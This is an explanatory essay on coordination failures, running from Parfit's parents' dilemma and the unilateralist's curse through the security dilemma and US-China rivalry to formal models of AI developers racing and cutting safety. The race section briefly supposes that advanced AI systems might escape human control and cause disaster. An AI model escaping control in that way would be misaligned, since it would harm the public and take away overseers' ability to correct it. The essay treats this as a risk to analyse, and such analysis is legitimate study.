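Concern also has to reach the right people. Apt and Schäfer apply their measure to firms that compete to sell the same product, counting only the firms' profits as the group's welfare. Firms that cared about each other's profits would behave like a cartel, at their customers' expense.

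Most people care more about some people than others, as parents do about their own children, and often they are right to. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two parents who can't communicate. Each can either give his own child some benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a somewhat larger one. If the benefits are 2 and 3, each child gets 2 when both parents put their own child first and 3 when both help the other's child. But whatever the other parent does, a parent gets 2 more for his own child by putting that child first. The parents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even though neither wants anything for himself.

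Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, saw this as a problem for ordinary morality, under which each of us should look after our own children, friends and dependants. If everyone succeeds in doing this, everyone's children can be worse off than if everyone had done something else. The blog post *Solving Prisoners Dilemma* (2005) points out that versions with many people are extremely common, for example when a group has to pay for something that benefits everyone. A government that puts its own citizens first can face the same problem as the parents.

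Parfit thought that anyone who accepts such a morality should revise it, so that in these cases everyone does what is better for all the children. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, rejects Parfit's claim that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Whoever is right, the practical problem remains, because a parent would have to value the other child at least two-thirds as much as his own before he would help that child unprompted. Few people would call a parent bad for falling short of that.

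If the parents could talk, honesty would be an easier way out than impartial love. A parent who broke an agreement to help each other's child would gain 2 for their own child, so the agreement holds if both parents care more about keeping their word than about that gain. The number *a* measures only how much people care, so honesty is one way good values can do more than the formula suggests.

Even people with identical aims can get stuck. Suppose the farms' payoffs change so that each gets 4 if both treat and 3 if both dump, while a lone dumper still gets 5 and a lone treater 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma for selfish farms. If each farm instead has an *a* of 1, both want the highest total, which is 8 if both treat, 6 if both dump, and 5 if only one treats. But if each expects the other to dump, both will dump, because treating alone would lower the total from 6 to 5. They end up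 with a total of 6 even though both would prefer 8.

Better values can't help these farms, because their values are already as good as they can be. Each farm needs only a little assurance that its neighbour will treat, and should treat too if it thinks the chance is more than one in four. Apt and Schäfer would rate this game as easy, since their measure depends only on whether the best outcome is *an* equilibrium, not on whether people will find it.

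Alexander describes a more extreme version, an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. They all hate the rule and obey it only because they expect the others to enforce it. One answer is that people would complain to their relatives over dinner, relatives wouldn't kill each other for complaining, and an agreement to ignore the rule would spread from family to family. Affection would help by giving people someone they could safely tell. Being the first to tell a neighbour would still be dangerous.

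### When anyone can act alone

A group of well-meaning people can do harm even if only one of them makes a mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

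In the model, several agents each decide whether to go ahead with a project, and it happens if even one of them does. All of them want it to happen only if it is good for everyone. But each has to estimate the project's value, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful. A single agent who acts on any positive estimate will go ahead if his error is larger than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, the chance that all hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty agents, that chance is 97 per cent. In another of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere, and it happens if even one decides that this is a good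 idea.

Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest plays no part in this. In one real case, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. He reportedly thought they "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Many others could have brought in wild rabbits and hadn't, but that made no difference once he did.

This would simply be an error if one agent acted alone, but with five agents it is also a coordination failure in the broad sense, because they could do much better by deciding together. A majority vote would approve the harmful project only about 3 per cent of the time, which is a far larger improvement than could be expected from making the agents kinder.

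The paper's proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or require a higher estimate before acting. If projects are on average neither good nor bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1. This cuts the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a project worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead with a project worth +1 is still 94 per cent.

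The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own estimates. A more careful agent would notice that his choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think the project is bad. But he can't conclude that he should never act, because if everyone reasoned that way, their inaction would reveal nothing about what they thought, and he might as well trust his own judgment. In equilibrium, agents with a favourable impression of the project act only some of the time.

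The post gives the example of fifteen agents whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, and who each want to act if the project is more likely good than bad. An agent with a favourable impression should then act about 15 per cent of the time. These figures imply that the group still goes ahead with a bad project about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for naive agents. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. As the post concludes, careful reasoning helps, but talking to each other helps far more.

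Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complains that people bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The model can't show how often acting alone is harmful, because that depends on how many of the projects people consider are bad. Bostrom and colleagues are unsure about some of their examples. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it, believing that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The paper says it may be too soon to judge whether they were wrong.

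Giving everyone a veto would also be a mistake. If any one of five agents can block a project worth +1, the same errors will block it 58 per cent of the time. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power, although national interest presumably explains many of their vetoes.

### Putting a price on selfishness and malice

Computer scientists have tried to measure how much damage selfishness and malice each do. The price of anarchy compares the total cost when everyone acts selfishly with the lowest total the group could achieve. If a game has several equilibria, the measure uses the worst one.

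A standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead to the same town. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes if every driver uses it and proportionally less if fewer do, so it takes 30 minutes if half use it. The narrow road is never slower, so every driver takes it, and they all spend 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60 divided by 45, or 4/3.

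The drivers on the wide road would gain nothing from this arrangement on any one day, so everyone would prefer it only if drivers took turns using that road. Concern for others would also help. If each driver cared about other people's time half as much as their own, two-thirds would take the narrow road and the average trip would take about 47 minutes. The price of anarchy therefore measures the combined effect of the situation and people's selfishness.

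*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) added the price of malice, which is how much worse the outcome gets when some players are malicious. Malicious players here want to raise everyone else's costs as far as possible and don't care about their own. The paper calls the price of malice and the price of anarchy "orthogonal", since a system can cope well with selfish players but badly with malicious ones, or the other way round. Taxes or payments can improve a system with a high price of anarchy, but malicious players ignore incentives, so often the only defence is to keep them out or limit their numbers.

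In the example, each owner in a network of computers can buy antivirus software or risk infection. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads through every unprotected computer connected to it. Selfish owners buy too little protection because they ignore the risk to others. Malicious owners claim to have the software but don't, so their computers link groups of unprotected computers that seemed to be separate. If the selfish owners don't know that some owners are malicious, the extra damage grows roughly with the square of the number of malicious owners.

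If the selfish owners do know that there are liars among them, the outcome can be better than if nobody were malicious. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that these owners plan for the worst possible arrangement of liars. Out of fear, they buy more protection, which also protects their neighbours.

For example, suppose four computers form a ring, the software costs $10, and an infection costs $19. Two neighbouring computers are unprotected and the other two have the software. Each unprotected computer has a two in four chance of infection, for an expected cost of $9.50, so its owner won't pay $10. An owner who dropped the software would join a group of three and face an expected cost of $14.25, so nobody drops it. The four owners' total expected cost is $39.

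Suppose they all believe that one of the others may be lying about having the software. Each of the two unprotected owners fears being in a group of three, so one of them buys it. If nobody is lying, the total cost falls to $34.75, so the fear of malice helps the group. If there is a liar, the three honest owners pay an average of either $8.25 or $9.83 each, depending on where the liar is, compared with $9.75 before, so a real liar can leave them better or slightly worse off.

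Kindness works better than fear in this ring. *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (Meier, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) studies the same kind of game with owners who also care about their immediate neighbours' costs. Here, if owners care about each neighbour just over a tenth as much as about themselves, one of the two unprotected neighbours will buy the software for the other's sake. The owner on the opposite side can then safely drop it, and the total cost falls to $29.50, the lowest possible. Meier and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium of this game among owners who care about their neighbours is never worse than the worst among selfish owners. But in some networks, owners who care more end up with higher costs than owners who care a little less.

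## Telling a frightened rival from an aggressive one

When the computer owners in the ring feared that one of them was lying, they bought software that also protected their neighbours. States that fear each other tend to buy weapons, which make their owners safer but their neighbours less safe. States that want only safety may therefore arm against each other. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem a year later.

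Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states often can't protect themselves without alarming other states, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows and worry only burglars. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. They were right, but they often forgot that their own fleet looked threatening to the Germans.

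Two states that arm against each other may be in a coordination failure that both regret, or one may want to conquer while the other is defending itself. The two cases can look the same from outside, but they require opposite policies.

### One arms build-up, two explanations

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models of how a state can misjudge a rival. In the spiral model, both sides are frightened. Each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility and answers with threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive and underestimates how hard the other will fight. Concessions then make war more likely, because the aggressor takes them as a sign of weakness. In both models, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state expects its policy to make the rival comply, but the policy helps to bring on a war instead.

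In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) calls the two kinds of rival greedy and insecure. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same measures can make an insecure one more dangerous. Jervis thinks that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants. They could agree on how each kind of state behaves and still recommend opposite policies towards Moscow or Beijing.

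A rival's weapons alone seldom show whether it is frightened or aggressive. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that nobody could now attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His inference was sound, but similar reasoning has gone badly wrong in other cases. As American troops neared the Chinese border during the Korean War, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought China knew the Americans were no threat to it and would therefore stay out. China attacked, and American leaders attributed this to constant hostility.

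Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everyone else knows it too, so they see no innocent reason for a rival to be alarmed. They also pay more attention to a new missile than to a withdrawal. The withdrawal of Soviet troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West.

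A growing exchange of threats doesn't prove that two rivals are in a spiral driven by fear. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s, until the Americans cut off Japan's oil in 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. Better understanding would not have removed the conflict, because Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the United States was willing to fight to stop it.

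### When fear is reasonable

How severe the security dilemma is depends on two variables, according to Jervis. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take the other side's territory or to hold one's own. The other is whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
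|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Very dangerous, because even peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggressors may still attack, and their build-up gives warning | Very safe |

The balance between attack and defence largely determines whether an arms race settles down. Suppose one side spends an extra 10 billion. If defence is cheap, the rival can restore its security with an extra 5 billion, the first side responds with 2.5 billion, and the increases shrink towards zero. If attack has the advantage and each side has to respond with one and a half times the other's last increase, the increases run 10, 15, 22.5 billion and keep growing.

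When defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade anyone, and neither can a railway gauge that doesn't fit the neighbours' trains, such as the one Russia had. In the 1970s, land-based missiles could destroy either the enemy's cities or its missiles. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines. Each superpower could therefore add submarine missiles without threatening the other's ability to strike back.

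Most weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon is one or the other depending on "which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can make an attack possible. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its troops from Israeli aircraft.

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in 1996 that theorists of the security dilemma had left out the aggressors. He argued that if every state wanted only security and knew that the others did too, none would have anything to fear, so the dilemma must start with states that want more than security.

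Charles Glaser replied the following year that the aggressor doesn't have to be real. A state can't observe another state's motives, so it may arm because the other *might* be greedy, even if neither is. Schweller is right that the security dilemma needs at least a suspicion of aggression, but that suspicion can come from a third country's behavior or from events in an earlier century. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) cites research showing that African groups with more exposure to conflict between 1400 and 1700 tend to be less trusting today.

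### How much trust is enough

Mistrust can be overcome, and Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when one state can reassure another. The theory starts from the question of how much trust a peaceful state needs before it should risk cooperating. Suppose two states each choose whether to arm or hold back, and a peaceful state has these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
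|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −2 |
| **Arm** | 3 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt, since the state would rather hold back if its rival does. But the rival may be an aggressor, which gets 5 instead of 3 from arming alone and so arms whatever happens. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, meaning that it will hold back if it expects the same in return. Holding back is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore the better choice when

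6*p* − 2 ≥ 2*p* + 1, or *p* ≥ 0.75.

If two peaceful states each see a 70 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, both arm and get a payoff of 1. Trust on one side isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose everyone knows that North is peaceful, but North thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that South is. North will arm, and South will arm too because it expects North to.

The threshold depends on the stakes as well as on the rival. If the payoff for being caught unarmed is −8 instead of −2, a state needs to be 90 per cent sure of its rival. If good defences raise that payoff from −2 to 0, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. Jervis's point about the advantage of attack and defence therefore also applies to how much trust a state needs.

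Taking turns can help. If the rival sees a state's move before choosing its own and responds in kind, arming never catches the rival off guard and is worth only 1. The state moving first should hold back if 6*p* − 2 ≥ 1, so trust of 0.5 is enough. But if the rival mistakes one peaceful move in ten for a hostile one, the threshold rises to 0.56. With four mistakes in ten it is 0.83, higher than when both states move at once.

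Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that, over many rounds, two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other. If they don't know, a single mistake can start a long conflict, because a state that suffers a hostile act can't tell whether its rival is aggressive or has misread something and is responding to it. Kydd concluded in a later book that conflicts between two peaceful states are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially when information is good. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that in a long relationship such conflicts can be quite likely even when mistakes are very rare.

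*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) reaches a still more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, both countries know that the other is peaceful, but each has a slightly imprecise estimate of whether attack or defence has the advantage. A country arms if its estimate clearly favours attack. A country whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence arms too, because it worries that its rival's estimate clearly favours attack. The same worry then spreads to countries with estimates still more favourable to defence. If arming is a safe enough choice, neither country cooperates, however strongly the evidence favours defence. In many of these cases, talking beforehand makes no difference.

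### Signals that an aggressor would not send

Promises do little to build trust because an aggressor can promise peace too. A gesture raises trust only if aggressors are less likely to make it than peaceful states are. Suppose a state's trust in its rival is 0.6 and the rival withdraws some tanks from the border. If a peaceful state would withdraw them 80 per cent of the time and an aggressor 20 per cent, trust rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86, and cooperation becomes worthwhile. If an aggressor would withdraw them 60 per cent of the time, trust rises only to 0.67.

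So an aggressor must stand to lose more from the gesture than it would gain. Kydd found that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. The prospect of later cooperation can make a peaceful state willing to take such a risk. Suppose the two states play the game above twice, and peaceful states cooperate in the second round only with a rival that held back in the first. A peaceful state that starts by holding back gets 4 twice against another peaceful state, and −2 followed by 1 against an aggressor. If it starts by arming, it gets 3 and then 1 against a peaceful state, and 1 twice against an aggressor. Holding back is the better start when 9*p* − 1 ≥ 2*p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least about 0.43, compared with 0.75 in a single round.

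An aggressor could also hold back in the first round in order to strike in the second. With these payoffs, that is worth trying only if *p* is above 0.5. So when *p* is between 0.43 and 0.5, only a peaceful state will risk holding back, and holding back proves that it is peaceful.

When trust is higher, an aggressor gains more by bluffing, so the gesture has to be riskier. If *p* is 0.6, an aggressor will still bluff when being exploited in the first round means a loss of 2, but not when it means a loss of 4. A peaceful state will take the risk in either case.

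In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw several tank divisions from eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to expand would have needed those forces. The announcement and other unilateral steps persuaded many Western officials that he had no such plans, though they had not believed decades of Soviet speeches about peace.

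### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Russia mobilised to back the Serbs, and within weeks Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had willingly risked a general war to make their country a world power. His best-known evidence was a list of war aims from the chancellor's office, dated September 1914, that included annexations and a German-led economic bloc across central Europe. Critics answered that a list drawn up after a month of fighting can't show why Germany went to war.

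On the spiral reading, no government wanted a major war. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later argued that each side had seen the other's weapons as a sign of hostility, which fed the arms race and hardened the alliances. Most leaders also believed that attack had the advantage and that whoever moved first would win quickly. The railway timetables that supposedly hurried governments into mobilising would have mattered much less without this belief.

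Jervis thinks it is partly misleading to ask whether Germany wanted to expand or to protect itself. Its leaders saw no way to simply keep what they had, so war looked like the best way both to gain power and to avoid a disastrous loss of it. With France on one side and Russia on the other, even a peaceful Germany would have been tempted to plan to defeat one of them quickly. France and Russia couldn't allow Germany to be strong enough to do that.

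The replacement test gives a mixed result. Less ambitious men in Berlin might have held Austria back, but they would have had the same neighbours and the same fears. Knowing what the war would be like would probably have done more to prevent it than replacing the leaders. Jervis doubts that knowing the strength of defence would have been enough to prevent war, since the Germans also believed that time was against them. But he thinks the leaders would have made concessions rather than fight if they had foreseen four years of slaughter.

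He also suspects that the German leaders would have gone to war even if they had known that Britain would fight, which supports Fischer's view. But he argues that it was too dangerous for Britain to let Germany win another war in Europe, whatever Germany's aims. By that stage, understanding German motives correctly might have changed little in British policy. It could have been more useful ten years earlier, when there was still time to reassure Germany or deter it.

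### A secret programme under a treaty

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. Three years later the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them, then greatly enlarged its own programme. The convention had no inspection system. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

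Ambition is an obvious explanation. Soviet scientists worked on plague and smallpox as weapons of mass killing, which went far beyond what they needed to protect their own people. Some of them also had an interest in promoting the programme, since military money could revive Soviet biology after decades of falling behind.

Some of the evidence for fear comes from Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, which developed the weapons behind a civilian front. After he left for the United States in 1992, he said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He had changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that it had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

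Alibek's beliefs are weak evidence of what the Soviet leaders believed. If the leaders simply wanted the weapons, they had good reason to tell their scientists that the Americans already had them. The secrecy also suggests aggression, because a hidden weapon can't deter anyone, and Jervis regards weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive. But a frightened state would also have had to hide a programme that broke a treaty. Ambition probably explains more of the programme than fear does, though fear may have made it easier to recruit scientists and keep them at work.

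In this case American mistrust was justified. An American who had put the chance of Soviet compliance above 75 per cent would have cooperated and been exploited. If Soviet leaders really thought the Americans were cheating, they made the opposite mistake, because the Americans had stopped.

### The United States and China

The Chinese and American governments both talk about AI in ways that would alarm a cautious rival. In 2017 China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the United States restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, citing their military uses. In March 2023 China's leader, Xi Jinping, accused Western countries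 led by the United States of containing and suppressing China.

China and the United States have also made gestures of cooperation. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and three days later China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These gestures required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of intentions. An aggressor that was behind in the race might favour a cooperative organisation as much as a frightened state would.

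In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing down AI development, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that getting companies and countries to slow the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Beijing can infer little about the American government's intentions from commitments by American companies.

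Amodei's worry about leaving powerful AI to authoritarian states is closer to the deterrence model, although he also wants to slow down. If China is greedy, the policy Glaser describes is to strengthen America's military advantages, show resolve and weaken China by economic and political means. The chip controls fit that policy well.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see more misunderstanding between America and China. Their example is Taiwan, which matters to AI because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said his country's policy on Taiwan hadn't changed and that China's had. China's defence minister blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and "outside forces". When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, but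 China saw it as a serious escalation.

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think the distinction matters less. They argue that great powers can never be sure of each other's intentions, so even one that cares mainly about survival will try to become as powerful as it can. On this view, China and the United States would both compete for the lead in AI whatever their leaders were like.

AI looks like a bad case when judged by Jervis's two variables. The same chips can run a hospital's software, a missile defence system or a cyberattack, so neither side can learn much about the other's intentions from how many it buys. Nobody knows whether attack will have the advantage. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. But if the first country to build a much more capable system could disable its rival's weapons, the race would belong in the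 most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

The best evidence of China's aims would be how it responds when pressure on it eases, because a frightened government should relax and an aggressive one should take advantage. The United States blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. They may have been preparing for a conflict, or they could equally have wanted to avoid depending on a supplier that had just cut China off. Easing pressure for longer, and in ways that are harder to reverse, would be a better test, but a riskier one if China turned out to be aggressive.

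China's behaviour where it holds the advantage is also informative. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. It suspended many of the controls the next month after a deal with the United States. The announcement came soon after Washington had widened its own restrictions, which suggests retaliation. But the controls applied to buyers all over the world, which retaliation against one country did not require.

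Internal documents would be more revealing than either, but a government that expected its rival to read them could plant false ones. An action that an aggressor would be reluctant to take would be easier to believe. For instance, China could let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres (if the two sides could agree on how to verify what the inspectors saw), or the United States could hold back its most capable systems while it was still ahead. Either step would deprive an aggressor of secrecy or a lead that it meant to use.

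People can also agree about how China is likely to behave and still disagree about whether to race it. Suppose two advisers both think there is an 80 per cent chance that China would hold back if the United States did. One believes that falling behind would be a disaster, with a payoff of −8, and otherwise accepts the payoffs in the table. He would favour holding back only if that chance were at least 90 per cent, so he favours racing. The other agrees about the −8 but thinks that racing is itself very dangerous, because the systems might escape human control. She puts the payoff of racing alone at 0 and of both racing at −6. She needs only a one in three chance that China would hold back, so she favours holding back. Better intelligence about Beijing would not settle their disagreement unless it changed the 80 per cent estimate a lot. Formal models of two states racing to superintelligence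 treat these payoffs in more detail.

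## Models of an AI race between self-interested developers

The two advisers who disagreed about racing China expected China to behave the same way, but they differed on how bad a race would be. Several researchers have built models that derive the payoffs of a race from assumptions about profit, danger and the speed of safety research. The developers in these models want to win or make money, and they give no weight to the public. But a disaster would ruin them too, so they still have a reason to be careful. The models differ on whether that reason is strong enough to stop a race.

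### Cutting safety to get ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

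A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team wins one time in *n*, and in those cases its chance of causing a disaster rises by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

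The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With a *µ* of 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

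More enmity (*e*) between teams makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With a *µ* of 5 and an *e* of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

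The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to neglect safety, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind.

Any risk in this model is a coordination failure. Suppose two teams have an *e* of 1 and know neither their own capability nor each other's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a one in four chance of building a working AI. If both chose full safety, each would have a one in two chance. But they would need new incentives to keep an agreement to be safe, as the farms did in the prisoner's dilemma, because a team facing a fully safe rival does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82.

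The risk can also disappear if the teams are less hostile. For two teams with no information about capability, this happens once *e* falls to 0.5. However, *e* covers lost profits and security as well as dislike, so a high *e* doesn't show that the teams have bad values.

### A race against safety research

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one decision and can't react to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speeds, which range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1.

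A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1. Both firms are safe while neither is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold.

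A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of exp(*aA* − *bB*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means advancing together at the threshold's speed. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b*, or 0.1 a year. If both pace, their profits grow half as fast, at 0.05 a year. A hazard of 0.05 a year cancels the extra growth from racing, and above that hazard both firms do better if both pace. The general cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

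For example, if the firms discount future profits at 0.2 a year, joint pacing is worth 6.7 times their current yearly profit. Joint racing is worth 7.7 times that profit at a hazard of 0.03, but only 5 times at a hazard of 0.1.

A firm deciding alone faces a different calculation. Suppose it is ahead, and its rival will race whatever it does. If it slows to the threshold's speed, its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.15 a year. The rival's progress hurts it equally either way. In return it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, so slowing down is worthwhile when the hazard is above 0.15. This gives three regions:

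| Hazard per year | Equilibrium | Better for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, and never lasting joint pacing | Racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both possible | Pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing | Pacing |

The middle region exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm deciding alone ignores that harm, but two firms deciding together would count it. If *b* were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same.

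Fudenberg and Koh use a strict equilibrium test, in which each firm's plan must be its best choice from every position the firms could be in. Racing fails this test above a hazard of 0.15 because a firm that was ahead would slow down. But when two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other would carry on. Under a looser test elsewhere in the paper, joint racing remains an equilibrium at any hazard, so a high hazard makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

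Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because pacing sacrifices less growth. Firms that are already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.2, two evenly matched firms will wait up to 2.3 years, but if the wait would be longer, they keep racing, even under the plan that normally leads to pacing.

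### When agreement between the firms doesn't help

A hazard of 0.03 a year is in the lowest region, but ten years above the threshold at that rate would carry a 26 per cent chance of disaster. The firms accept this risk because faster growth makes up for the profits they might lose, so they would choose to race even if they met to agree on a speed.

The harm in this region is therefore an externality. The people who would die in a disaster have no say in the firms' decisions, and an agreement between the firms does not help them. Better monitoring or more trust would only help the firms carry out a plan that suits them both.

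Better values would make a difference, because the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. Firms would not have to give these losses much weight. At a hazard of 0.03 and a discount rate of 0.2, both firms would prefer joint pacing if each counted a disaster as costing it an extra 7.9 years of current profit. For a firm with annual profits of $10 billion, that is $79 billion, or about $10 for each person alive.

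In the middle region, the same race is a coordination failure because both firms prefer pacing but can get stuck racing. It resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, since pacing is also an equilibrium. A firm could gain by pulling ahead if its rival never reacted, but it holds back because the rival might race in response. This argument applies Nash's point about repeated play to firms that watch each other continuously.

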